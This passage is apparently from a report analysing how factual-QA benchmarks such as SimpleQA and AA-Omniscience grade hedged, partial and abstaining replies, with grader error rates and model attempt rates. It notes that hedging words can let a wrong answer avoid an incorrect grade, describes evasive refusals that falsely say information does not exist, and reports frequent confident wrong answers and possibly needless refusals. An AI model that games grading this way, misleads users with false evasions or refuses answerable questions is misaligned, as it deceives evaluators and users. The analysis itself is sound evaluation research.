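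Partial answers are harder to grade. An incomplete reply that doesn't contradict the reference answer should be graded as not attempted, as in the prompt's example where the model says that Obama has two children and that one is Malia, but that it isn't sure about the other. Yet the prompt also lists the one-word reply "Malia" as incorrect, although it contradicts the reference answer only if it is read as claiming that she is the only child. Wei and colleagues were similarly strict when they checked the third trainer's answers. Seven of the thirteen mistakes they attributed to the trainer were incomplete answers, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year. In practice, a model seems to avoid an incorrect grade for a partial answer mainly by saying that something is missing.

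Hedging has a different effect on numbers. If the reference answer is 120k citations, the prompt counts "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Adding "around" to a wrong number therefore stops it from counting as an error, while adding "I think" to a wrong name doesn't. A model that habitually writes "around" could have higher precision than one that gives the same numbers without it. The prompt is also inconsistent about how exact numbers must be. It requires them to be correct to the last significant figure, but it accepts "1.75" for a man whose height is 1.73 metres.

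### The stress test in SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues looked for replies that this prompt doesn't clearly settle. They collected replies to their questions from several models and had the grader grade each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a low temperature, the grader nearly always returns its most probable grade, even when the decision is close. Raising the temperature makes it pick less probable grades more often, so close decisions produce a mixture of grades. Haas and colleagues then read the replies whose grades varied most.

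They found four recurring patterns. Two of them concern correctness:

- **Extra information.** Asked who governed Assam between two dates in 1949, a model named the right man but added that he served until 1950.
- **Approximate numbers.** Asked how many stars an astronomer could classify per hour, a model worked out 180 from a rate of three per minute. The reference answer was 200.

The other two concern whether the model attempted an answer at all:

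- **Claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find.** The reply about the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán is an example.
- **Soft refusals, hedges and pushback.** Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number but makes clear that it was a very long time. The reference answer was seven.

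The *Severance* reply shows why these cases are hard to grade. It gives no number, so it doesn't directly contradict "seven", and the grader could call it not attempted. But if the reference answer is right, the claim that the show never gives the number is false, and a user who believed it would stop looking. A plain "I don't know" would not mislead the user like this. SimpleQA's prompt includes examples of a flat denial (Obama has no children) and an admission of ignorance, but none in between.

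The stress test finds replies that the grader marks differently across runs, so it misses replies that the grader gets wrong every time. For example, if a grader marked every soft refusal as incorrect in all ten runs, the test would show no disagreement. Haas and colleagues also don't report what share of replies fell into each pattern, so the results don't show how much the problem changes a model's scores.

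### The repairs

Haas and colleagues rewrote the prompt, expanding it from 963 words to 1,124. The grader should now consider only the part of a reply that answers the question, and ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the reference answer. If a reply names several candidates, the grader judges the one it commits to, or marks the reply as not attempted if it commits to none. The example with Malia, Jackie and Joey therefore moved from the incorrect list to the not-attempted list. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is still incorrect because it asserts all three names. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" would presumably stay incorrect for the same reason, while "either van Dijk or Weghorst" would become not attempted.

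Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent a model from benefiting by listing guesses in the hope that one was right. Their new rule counts such a list as not attempted, but the old instructions were harsher and counted it as an error. With an error penalty of p = 1, a list that used to lose a point now scores zero. A model that often offers alternatives will have a lower attempt rate under the new prompt and, unless the old grader was already lenient, higher precision.

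The new prompt also has more examples of evasion, and it now explicitly counts replies as not attempted if they say that the model can't find any information or that "the provided text" doesn't contain it. This should settle how to grade cases like the Guzmán reply. The *Severance* reply is less clear, because it makes a claim about the show rather than about what the model could find.

For numbers, Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each reference answer. Small counts, generally up to 50, still need an exact match. The margin is about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. When the reference answer was 8,282 United Nations volunteers, a reply of 8,333 was graded incorrect. It is now correct because the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. Some ranges are stricter than the old grading. For the 120k citations, the old prompt accepted 115k and 124k, while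 the new one accepts only 118k to 122k. "Around 100k" is still graded as not attempted.

The ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, before the set was cut to its final 1,000. A gain of almost two points would look like progress if it came from a new model. There is no such figure for the changes to how hedged and evasive replies are graded, which affect the attempt rate more directly.

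### Where other graders draw the line

Jackson and colleagues use a fourth grade in AA-Omniscience, partially correct, for some replies that would be hard to fit into the other three, but the grader then has to decide where that grade begins and ends. In one of the grading prompt's examples, a company earned 100 million and the reply "100.2 million" is graded correct. In another, the profit was 28 million and the reply "28.1 million" is graded only partially correct because it is more detailed than necessary. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is graded incorrect when the answer is "1.5.0", even though the prompt's explanation describes it as correct but incomplete.

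Admitting ignorance affects the grade more here than in SimpleQA. In one example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the reply is graded as not attempted because it includes a statement of ignorance. Only replies that refuse, omit the answer, state ignorance or ask for more context get this grade. An evasive reply could count as omitting the answer, but it could also count as incorrect, since that grade covers anything that "differs in meaning" from the reference.

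Jackson and colleagues chose their grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human grading better than three other models, including GPT-5. They don't publish the agreement rates or say how well the models graded abstentions. *AbstentionBench* compares several judges and uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to save time and money. It has one judge detect abstention and another assess correctness on answerable questions, so a single reply can count as both an abstention and a correct answer.

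Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) use a much shorter grading prompt in *Cortex*, a study of how to build information from a model's prompt into its parameters. They use SimpleQA to check that the model keeps its older knowledge. Their grader marks a reply as incorrect if it is "wrong, incomplete, contradictory, or adds a false claim", and as not attempted if the model admits ignorance, refuses or is too vague to make a factual claim. The reply that names Malia and admits not knowing the other daughter fits both descriptions. The reply about the governor of Assam would be marked incorrect if the date it added were wrong, whereas the grader for SimpleQA Verified should ignore the date.

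The table compares the four prompts. Where no rule or example covers a reply directly, the grade depends on the grader's judgement.

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidates, no choice | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted if it admits ignorance | No direct rule |
| Part of the answer and nothing else | Incorrect | Incorrect | Partially correct or incorrect | Incorrect |
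| Part of the answer, with an admission that the rest is missing | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect or not attempted |
| Right answer with a false detail about something else | Correct, but grades vary | Correct | No direct rule | Incorrect |

The judge in *Cortex* also doesn't receive the whole reply. A program first extracts a boxed or tagged answer or a line marked as final. If it finds none, it passes on the last non-empty line. The SimpleQA question comes with no format instructions, so the tested model has no particular reason to mark its answer. If it wrote "Wout Weghorst" on one line and "You may want to check the match report" on the next, the judge would receive only the advice and would probably grade the reply as not attempted. The study compares each model before and after an update, so a constant error of this kind would partly cancel out, unless the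 update changed how the model lays out its replies.

Some researchers have no neutral grade for abstention. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models can combine facts they know, grades a reply that there is insufficient evidence as correct when the question concerns something the model could not have learned, such as an invented entity. It grades the same reply as incorrect when the question is about a real fact from before the end of the model's training data. This makes sense for a test of whether models can use their knowledge, but precision computed from these grades would equal accuracy on the questions about real facts.

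### How often graders make mistakes

Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each of SimpleQA's three grades, in what they describe as an informal check, and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. A sample this small can't rule out an error rate of 2%, and it doesn't show how well the grader classifies the borderline replies that Haas and colleagues later singled out.

The grader looks less reliable in the check of the third trainer's answers, where 15 of the 56 answers it marked wrong (27%) were right. The two results are compatible because the trainer was right far more often than the models of the time. When most answers are right, a large share of the few "incorrect" grades will be mistakes, even if the grader rarely rejects a right answer. The same will happen with language models as they become more accurate.

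Moon tested three graders more formally. Two were language models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, which both used SimpleQA's instructions. The third was a simple program that counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unable to answer". It marked any other reply correct if it contained the reference answer or an accepted variant, and wrong otherwise. Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or what grades they had received. Claude, a separate AI model, also labelled them, and Moon settled the disagreements.

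On 240 randomly chosen replies, Qwen3-30B matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 95.4% and the phrase-matching program 83.8%. On the other 60 replies, where Qwen3-30B and the program had disagreed, Qwen3-30B was right 86.7% of the time and the program 10.0%. Phrase matching would count "I'm not sure, but I think it was Weghorst" as an abstention although the model gives a name, and it would count an evasive reply with none of the listed phrases as a wrong answer.

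The choice of grader changed two of the study's conclusions. With Qwen3-30B as the grader, Moon found that models answered somewhat more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold in the prompt, but this result disappeared with the phrase-matching program. Moon also tested whether models would withhold fewer right answers if they abstained according to their own advance estimates of whether they knew the answer. They would not according to Qwen3-30B's grades, but they would according to the phrase-matching program's. The choice of grader can therefore affect conclusions about whether models act on what they know about their own knowledge, as well as the size of a score.

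In one case, the method of identifying abstentions also had a large effect on the score. Moon scored the released version of the small model OLMo 3 in two ways at a stated threshold of 75%, where an error loses three points. The two scores differed by 0.309 points per question, and 0.273 of this came from identifying abstentions with Qwen3-30B for one score and with the phrase-matching program for the other.

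Even the better grader did worse on difficult replies. In a later sample of 100 replies, half of them deliberately chosen as hard cases, Qwen3-30B matched the final labels 89% of the time, while the program's rule for abstentions matched them 52% of the time. Claude matched 98%, but this probably overstates its accuracy, because Moon settled the final labels using two sets of labels, one of which came from Claude.

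How much a 3% error rate matters depends on where the errors fall. If the grader in the earlier example marked just three of the 20 soft refusals as incorrect, precision would drop from 50% to 48.2%. Differences between models are often no larger than that. The errors would matter less in a comparison if they affected all models equally, but models differ in how often they evade questions and how they word their evasions.

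### Agreement is not validity

Researchers often check their labels by having two people label the same replies and measuring how often they agree. High agreement shows that the raters applied the same rule, but that rule can be wrong, as Sadi and colleagues found in their study of questions with missing information.

Two of the authors each labelled about half of the replies, and both labelled a shared set that included 120 replies to factual questions. They agreed on 92.5% of these 120, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.853, which is strong agreement by the usual standards. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) The study's rules required them to label a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer or only asked for clarification, but both labelled all 19 such replies in the shared set "incorrect".

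These 19 shared mistakes counted as agreement. The raters gave the same label to 111 of the 120 replies, so both were right on at most 92 of the 120, or 77%.

Sadi and colleagues then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language and changed 247 labels to abstention. Replies that offered a candidate answer kept their labels. An AI assistant flagged replies for the review, and the researchers checked the decisions. They published each changed label next to the original so that others can check it. The review could have missed evasive replies that used none of the expected wording.

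The correction greatly changes the results for questions with missing information. With the corrected labels, the five models attempted 471 of 710 and got about 226 right, for an attempt rate of 66% and a precision of 48%. The audit relabeled 238 replies to these questions. If all of them had originally counted as wrong answers, the attempt rate would have been almost 100% and the precision 32%. The original precision was slightly higher because a few had counted as correct. With the original labels, it would have seemed that the models never detected missing information. An earlier version of the study reported figures based on those labels.

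Language-model graders can share mistakes. Moon's two graders agreed on whether the model had abstained in 97.5% of replies, but they worked from the same instructions, so any flaw in those would have affected both. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging over several judges can't remove an error they share. In its example, the reference list omits a correct answer, so every judge that relies on the list tends to mark that answer down.

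For *Composition Collapse*, a human annotator judged each case without seeing the automatic grade, then rechecked only the cases where the two differed. This can correct the annotator's slips, but it misses every case that both got wrong, and it raises the measured agreement whenever the annotator changes a judgement to match the automatic grade.

As a simpler check, Sadi and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of labels with the rubric's categories before analysing anything. This would have worked in their case, because the raters had not labelled any written reply to a factual question as an abstention, although half of the questions had been edited to remove what they were about. The final count of 251 abstentions consists of the 247 changed labels and four replies that ran out of space before the model produced any text.

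## What released models do on factual benchmarks

Two models that answer about the same number of questions correctly can give very different numbers of wrong answers, mostly because their attempt rates differ. Some models answer almost every question, while others decline more than half of the same set. Published results show the size of these gaps but rarely their cause, because models from different developers differ in many other ways.

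### SimpleQA in 2024

When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA in 2024, they tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since replaced these, but later results show much the same pattern.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% | 38.4% |
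| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% | 8.2% |

(Wei and colleagues give GPT-4o's precision as 38.0%, but precision can't be lower than accuracy. The 38.6% here follows from the other columns.)

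GPT-4o left 1.0% of the questions unattempted and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0%, but their F-scores differ by only 3.4 points. Per 100 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 9 fewer right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o. If a right answer earns one point, Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.38 points.

The attempt rate also varied among OpenAI's models. o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, got almost the same share of questions right as GPT-4o mini. But it declined far more often and gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

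On these questions, o1-preview gave more right answers than GPT-4o and fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o could not have matched it by declining more often, because that would not have added right answers. Even if GPT-4o had correctly answered every question it declined, its accuracy would have been 39.2%, still below o1-preview's 42.7%.

### SimpleQA Verified in 2025

In 2025, Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on their cleaned version of the benchmark. The "Hedged" column in their table gives the share of questions not attempted and does not measure hedged wording. The table below orders the models by attempt rate. The incorrect share is the attempt rate minus accuracy.

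| Model | Attempt rate | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.6% | 47.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 62.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 69.1% | 28.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 73.5% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 32.7% | 63.7% | 33.9% |
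| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 10.2% | 73.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 42.2% | 10.2% | 32.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 23.1% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 36.9% |

Nine models attempted at least 84% of the questions, while the other four (Anthropic's two models and the two small versions of GPT-5) attempted at most 42.2%.

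GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both got 10.2% of the questions right, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers. To match GPT-5 nano by attempting fewer questions, Flash Lite would have had to drop 418 of its 840 answers without losing any of its 102 correct ones. GPT-5 nano's result therefore lies above Flash Lite's trade-off curve, unless Flash Lite could have picked out its errors perfectly.

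GPT-5 attempted more than twice as many questions as GPT-5 mini, and its far greater knowledge doesn't account for the difference. Of the questions each model didn't get right, GPT-5 answered 89% wrongly and GPT-5 mini only 28%, and they declined the rest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) suggests why a small model might recognise its limits more easily. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether it is enough to answer. This may partly explain the difference, but small size alone doesn't make a model decline often, as GPT-4o mini attempted 99.1% of SimpleQA.

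### o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini

OpenAI uses two of its small models to argue that scoring models by accuracy rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's testing and safety.

SimpleQA Verified and the 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues also include results for models with the same or nearly the same names.

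| Results | Newer model: correct / incorrect / not attempted | o4-mini: correct / incorrect / not attempted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SimpleQA | 22% / 26% / 52% | 24% / 75% / 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, SimpleQA | 16.0% / 20.8% / 63.2% | 20.6% / 76.8% / 2.6% |
| Haas and colleagues, SimpleQA Verified | 17.3% / 23.1% / 59.6% | 23.0% / 73.5% / 3.5% |

The models differ in the same way in all three rows, but the newer model's attempt rate on SimpleQA is 48% in one row and 37% in another. If these are the same model, a difference in setup or version changed its attempt rate by 11 points. Gaps of that size between models from separate reports may therefore mean little.

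In OpenAI's results, GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted about half as many questions as o4-mini but got nearly as many right. If o4-mini had matched that attempt rate by dropping answers at random, its precision would have been about 24%. If it had dropped only wrong answers, its precision would have been about 50%, the highest it could have reached at that rate. GPT-5-thinking-mini's precision was 46%, close to that maximum.

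GPT-5-thinking-mini doesn't seem to have done this by knowing much more than o4-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess, GPT-5-mini was only slightly more accurate. If the same holds for OpenAI's results, GPT-5-thinking-mini could have got about a quarter of the questions right by guessing when unsure, and it gave most of those right answers while attempting less than half the test. A model that chose its attempts at random would have given only about half of them. This is good evidence that GPT-5-thinking-mini can distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones. We can't tell whether o4-mini is worse at this, because it declined too few questions.

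### AA-Omniscience from 2025 to 2026

AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, then revise or remove ambiguous ones. For example, the program added a court and a year to a question about a case on remoteness of damage in contract law, because several cases fitted the first version. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might affect the scores of models from the same family.

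Although the prompt encourages models to admit ignorance, 35 of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the other attempted 42%. xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting were the most accurate at 39%, but with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, they got about 39% and 49% of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right and about 31% wrong, which gave it the highest Omniscience Index, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

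Larger models with public parameters tended to be more accurate, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, meaning it answered 26% of the remaining questions wrong, or about 22% of all questions.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13. It was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, which puts its accuracy at about 53% and its share of wrong answers at about 40%. Scores rose much further in 2026. On 5 September, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' benchmark with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54, followed by Claude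 Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the index. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figures below are calculated from its index and its hallucination rate of 11%.

| Date and version | Model | Correct | Incorrect | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, first version | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| November 2025, first version | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 13 |
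| September 2026, first version | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |
| October 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| October 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 |

The leaderboard's summary doesn't give GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. The third-highest accuracy in September was 65%, so Astra got at most 65% right and 21% wrong.

Anthropic and Google reached their high scores in different ways. On the first version of the index, the score rose by about 38 points from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5.1, with about 31 points from more right answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones. The newer model gives a right or wrong answer to about 91% of the questions, up from 67%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, also rose from about 49% to 73%. Most of the gain therefore comes from what the model can recall or work out. Its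 precision rose from about 54% to 74%, but greater knowledge could account for that.

Google's gain came mainly from fewer wrong answers. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of right answers rose by about 6 points and the share of wrong answers fell by 35, even though the later version of the test has fewer easy questions. A stricter threshold for answering would explain some of this, but probably not all. If Gemini 3 Pro had dropped 35 of its 40 wrong answers per 100 questions and kept every right one, it would still have had 53 right answers to Carbon's 59. Carbon must store more facts, be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or both. Running both models again with an instruction to answer every question would help separate these explanations.

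Of the two newest models in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.54, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when it is below that. Carbon's precision is 93% and Fable's is 76%, but Carbon declined more often. If Fable had declined as often, its precision could have been anywhere from 76%, if it chose the extra questions to decline at random, to 100%, if it declined every question it would have got wrong.

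The hallucination rate alone gives a poor picture of these models. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, but it is a very small model and its accuracy was far below the highest. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on v1.1, at 4%, but its index isn't among the top three, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly.

High rates are also easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model, but this is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis listed the model's accuracy as 54% in March 2026, so it was wrong on about 42% of all questions. The same list showed a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.1, which is incompatible with that model's launch results and is probably a data error.

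### Two small models on three tests

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B are open-weight models of similar size. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested them and 23 other models by requesting overviews of about 200 words on random entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each request named three details to include, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A program first sorted the replies into abstentions, replies that resembled the entry's Wikipedia description and replies that did not.

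| Model | Resembled the description | Did not | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

The results suggest that Llama has at least roughly as much knowledge of this kind as Gemma, and perhaps more. Robertson and colleagues take the equal figures in the first column to mean that the two models have equally broad knowledge, but Llama declined almost a third of the requests and might have described some of those subjects correctly. Gemma declined so few that describing all of those subjects correctly would have raised its figure to at most 41.3%. The program is also a rough measure, since its sorting matched human judgement only 79% of the time.

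KGHaluBench gives an abstention one point and an answer up to three, one for each correct detail. The points for abstaining account for almost all of the gap between Llama's score of 28.9% and Gemma's 19.5%. Abstentions contributed about 10 percentage points to Llama's score and 1 to Gemma's, while correct details contributed between 18 and 19 percentage points to each.

The same two models have different results on short questions. For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, so that the facts would probably be in the tested models' training data. They divided the pages into ten levels of difficulty by how prominent each page is within Wikipedia. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models they tested. The incorrect share is calculated from the refusal rate and the error rate among answers.

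| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 83.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.5% | 58.6% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1% | 17.9% | 52.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 40.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0% | 24.4% | 56.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 54.9% |

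Here Gemma gave twice as many right answers as Llama 3.1 8B and seven times as many wrong ones. Llama refused 83% of the questions, so its 8.7% accuracy is a poor measure of how much it knows. Bang and colleagues call these refusals "false" because Wikipedia contains the answers, but a model doesn't retain everything in its training data, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the short questions in HalluLens and 23% of the requests in another part of that benchmark, which asks for longer answers and leaves out the most obscure pages. It refused 31% of the requests in KGHaluBench. Gemma refused 23%, 4% and 2.5%, respectively. Llama refused more often than Gemma in all three tests, but neither model has a single attempt rate that applies to all factual questions.

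The two 70B Llama models make a closer comparison because they are the same size and come from the same developer. The later one, Llama 3.3, attempted 32 more questions per 100, with about 10 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. If it gave the same answers as the older model where both attempted a question, its extra answers were right only about 30% of the time, compared with the older model's precision of 63%. We would expect this if the main change was a lower threshold for answering, but the models may have given different answers to the same questions, so the totals can't confirm it.

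Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet refused almost exactly the same share of questions, so refusal rate can't explain Llama's higher precision. Either Llama could answer more questions correctly, or it was better at refusing the ones it would have got wrong. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because the error rate among Llama's answers stayed fairly constant across difficulty levels. It seems to have refused many of the harder questions it would have got wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet also refused more often on obscure topics, but a larger share of its answers there were wrong.

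### Why the cause of a low attempt rate remains unknown

Some models abstain often across several benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini declined about 60% or more of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and about half of those in KGHaluBench, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined at most 2% in either. This consistency suggests that the difference comes from the models rather than from one set of questions. The cause could be a gap in knowledge, training that rewards caution or a better ability to recognize which questions the model can answer, but these results can't separate them because all three can differ at once.

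SimpleQA kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models answered wrongly, so the writers had to discard any question on which all four abstained. This probably makes models similar to those four look less likely to abstain than they would on unfiltered questions of the same difficulty.

Haas and colleagues added their own filter, at several stages favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 then had significantly lower F-scores than on the original test, by 3.5 to 4.4 points, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The filter may have caused these losses, since it used GPT-4o and a predecessor of the two Claude models. But Google's newer models showed no significant change, even though the filter also used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

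Training data also differ. Robertson and colleagues list knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which a model's training data end, from December 2023 to March 2025. SimpleQA's questions don't require a late cutoff, but training data with a later cutoff could contain more pages about the same fact, or the benchmark itself, which has been public since 2024. A model that had memorised the answers would attempt more questions and get more of them right, without being any better at recognising what it knows in general. Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of its questions for this reason. When it launched v1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is no sign of widespread memorisation on that benchmark.

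A leaderboard entry may also describe more than one model. Artificial Analysis tests some models at several reasoning settings, and it lists Anthropic's newest models with a "fallback". If the fallback is a second model that answers some of the questions, the attempt rate is for both models combined.

Changing the prompt alone can change a model's attempt rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran its own tests with Haas and colleagues' benchmark. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors and asks for a single best guess. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions without the instruction, and declined under 1% with it.

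These models could therefore give an answer to almost every question they had declined. Epoch AI replaced its old scores with accuracy under the new instruction, which better measures how much a model knows because hardly any abstentions remain. But Epoch AI doesn't report how many of the newly answered questions each model got right. Without that number, we can't tell whether Claude Haiku 4.5's 82% was mostly needless abstentions or mostly avoided errors.

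## Declining for reasons other than not knowing

Besides not knowing the answer, a model may decline a question because the question or the supplied text is flawed, because the topic is sensitive, or because of who seems to be asking.

### Questions with something missing

Sadi and colleagues asked 142 questions, like the one about Geronimo's tribe, with and without a key detail. Of these, 78 covered general topics and came mostly from a trivia set, while 64 covered specialist topics and came from TruthfulQA and from medical and legal exam questions. Five models answered both versions of every question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the results. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

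The models were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Together they gave 710 replies to each version.

| Result | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Incorrect | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among attempts | 39.1% | 52.0% |

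Removing the detail reduced correct answers by 28 points but wrong answers by only 4. The models declined some questions they would otherwise have got wrong, but they also made new mistakes by guessing what the question was about.

The error rates in the table cover different sets of questions, because the models attempted fewer of the incomplete ones. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It was right only on the full version in 97 of these cases and right only on the incomplete version in 20. The error rate in these cases was therefore about 16 points higher on the incomplete versions, compared with 13 points higher in the table.

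These counts also imply that the models had correctly answered the full version of about 123 of the 239 incomplete questions they declined, so in about half of these cases they could give the expected answer when they knew what the question was about. They still had reason to decline, because "Of which tribe was this chief?" has no single answer. The answer key stayed the same, so a model that named the tribe of a different chief was marked wrong. Part of the 52% error rate therefore reflects wrong guesses about what the question meant rather than false beliefs about the world.

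The five models each declined between 31.7% and 35.9% of the incomplete questions, but their guesses differed in accuracy. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. Some of the shortened questions still had one strongly likely answer, so Nemotron may have been better at choosing which ones to attempt or at guessing what they meant.

Models got incomplete specialist questions wrong 38 percentage points more often than full general ones; the prediction was a gap of at least 15. But the two sets of questions differ in topic as well as completeness. Specialist questions had a much higher error rate overall (57.4% against 34.0%), and just over half of them came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to invite mistakes. The comparison between two versions of the same question is better evidence of the effect of a missing detail.

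The question set is small, and 14 questions refer to answer options that the models weren't given. Without those 14, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The models ran at temperature 0 with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and longer reasoning might help them detect more missing details. The clarification rate also depends on AI-assisted relabelling of 247 replies.

Asking for clarification is the right reply when a question has several plausible readings with different answers and nothing in the conversation favours one. If one reading is much more likely, the model can answer and state its assumption, which saves the user a second message and makes a misunderstanding easy to spot. Only 27 of the models' 471 attempts at incomplete questions named an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

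### Flawed passages

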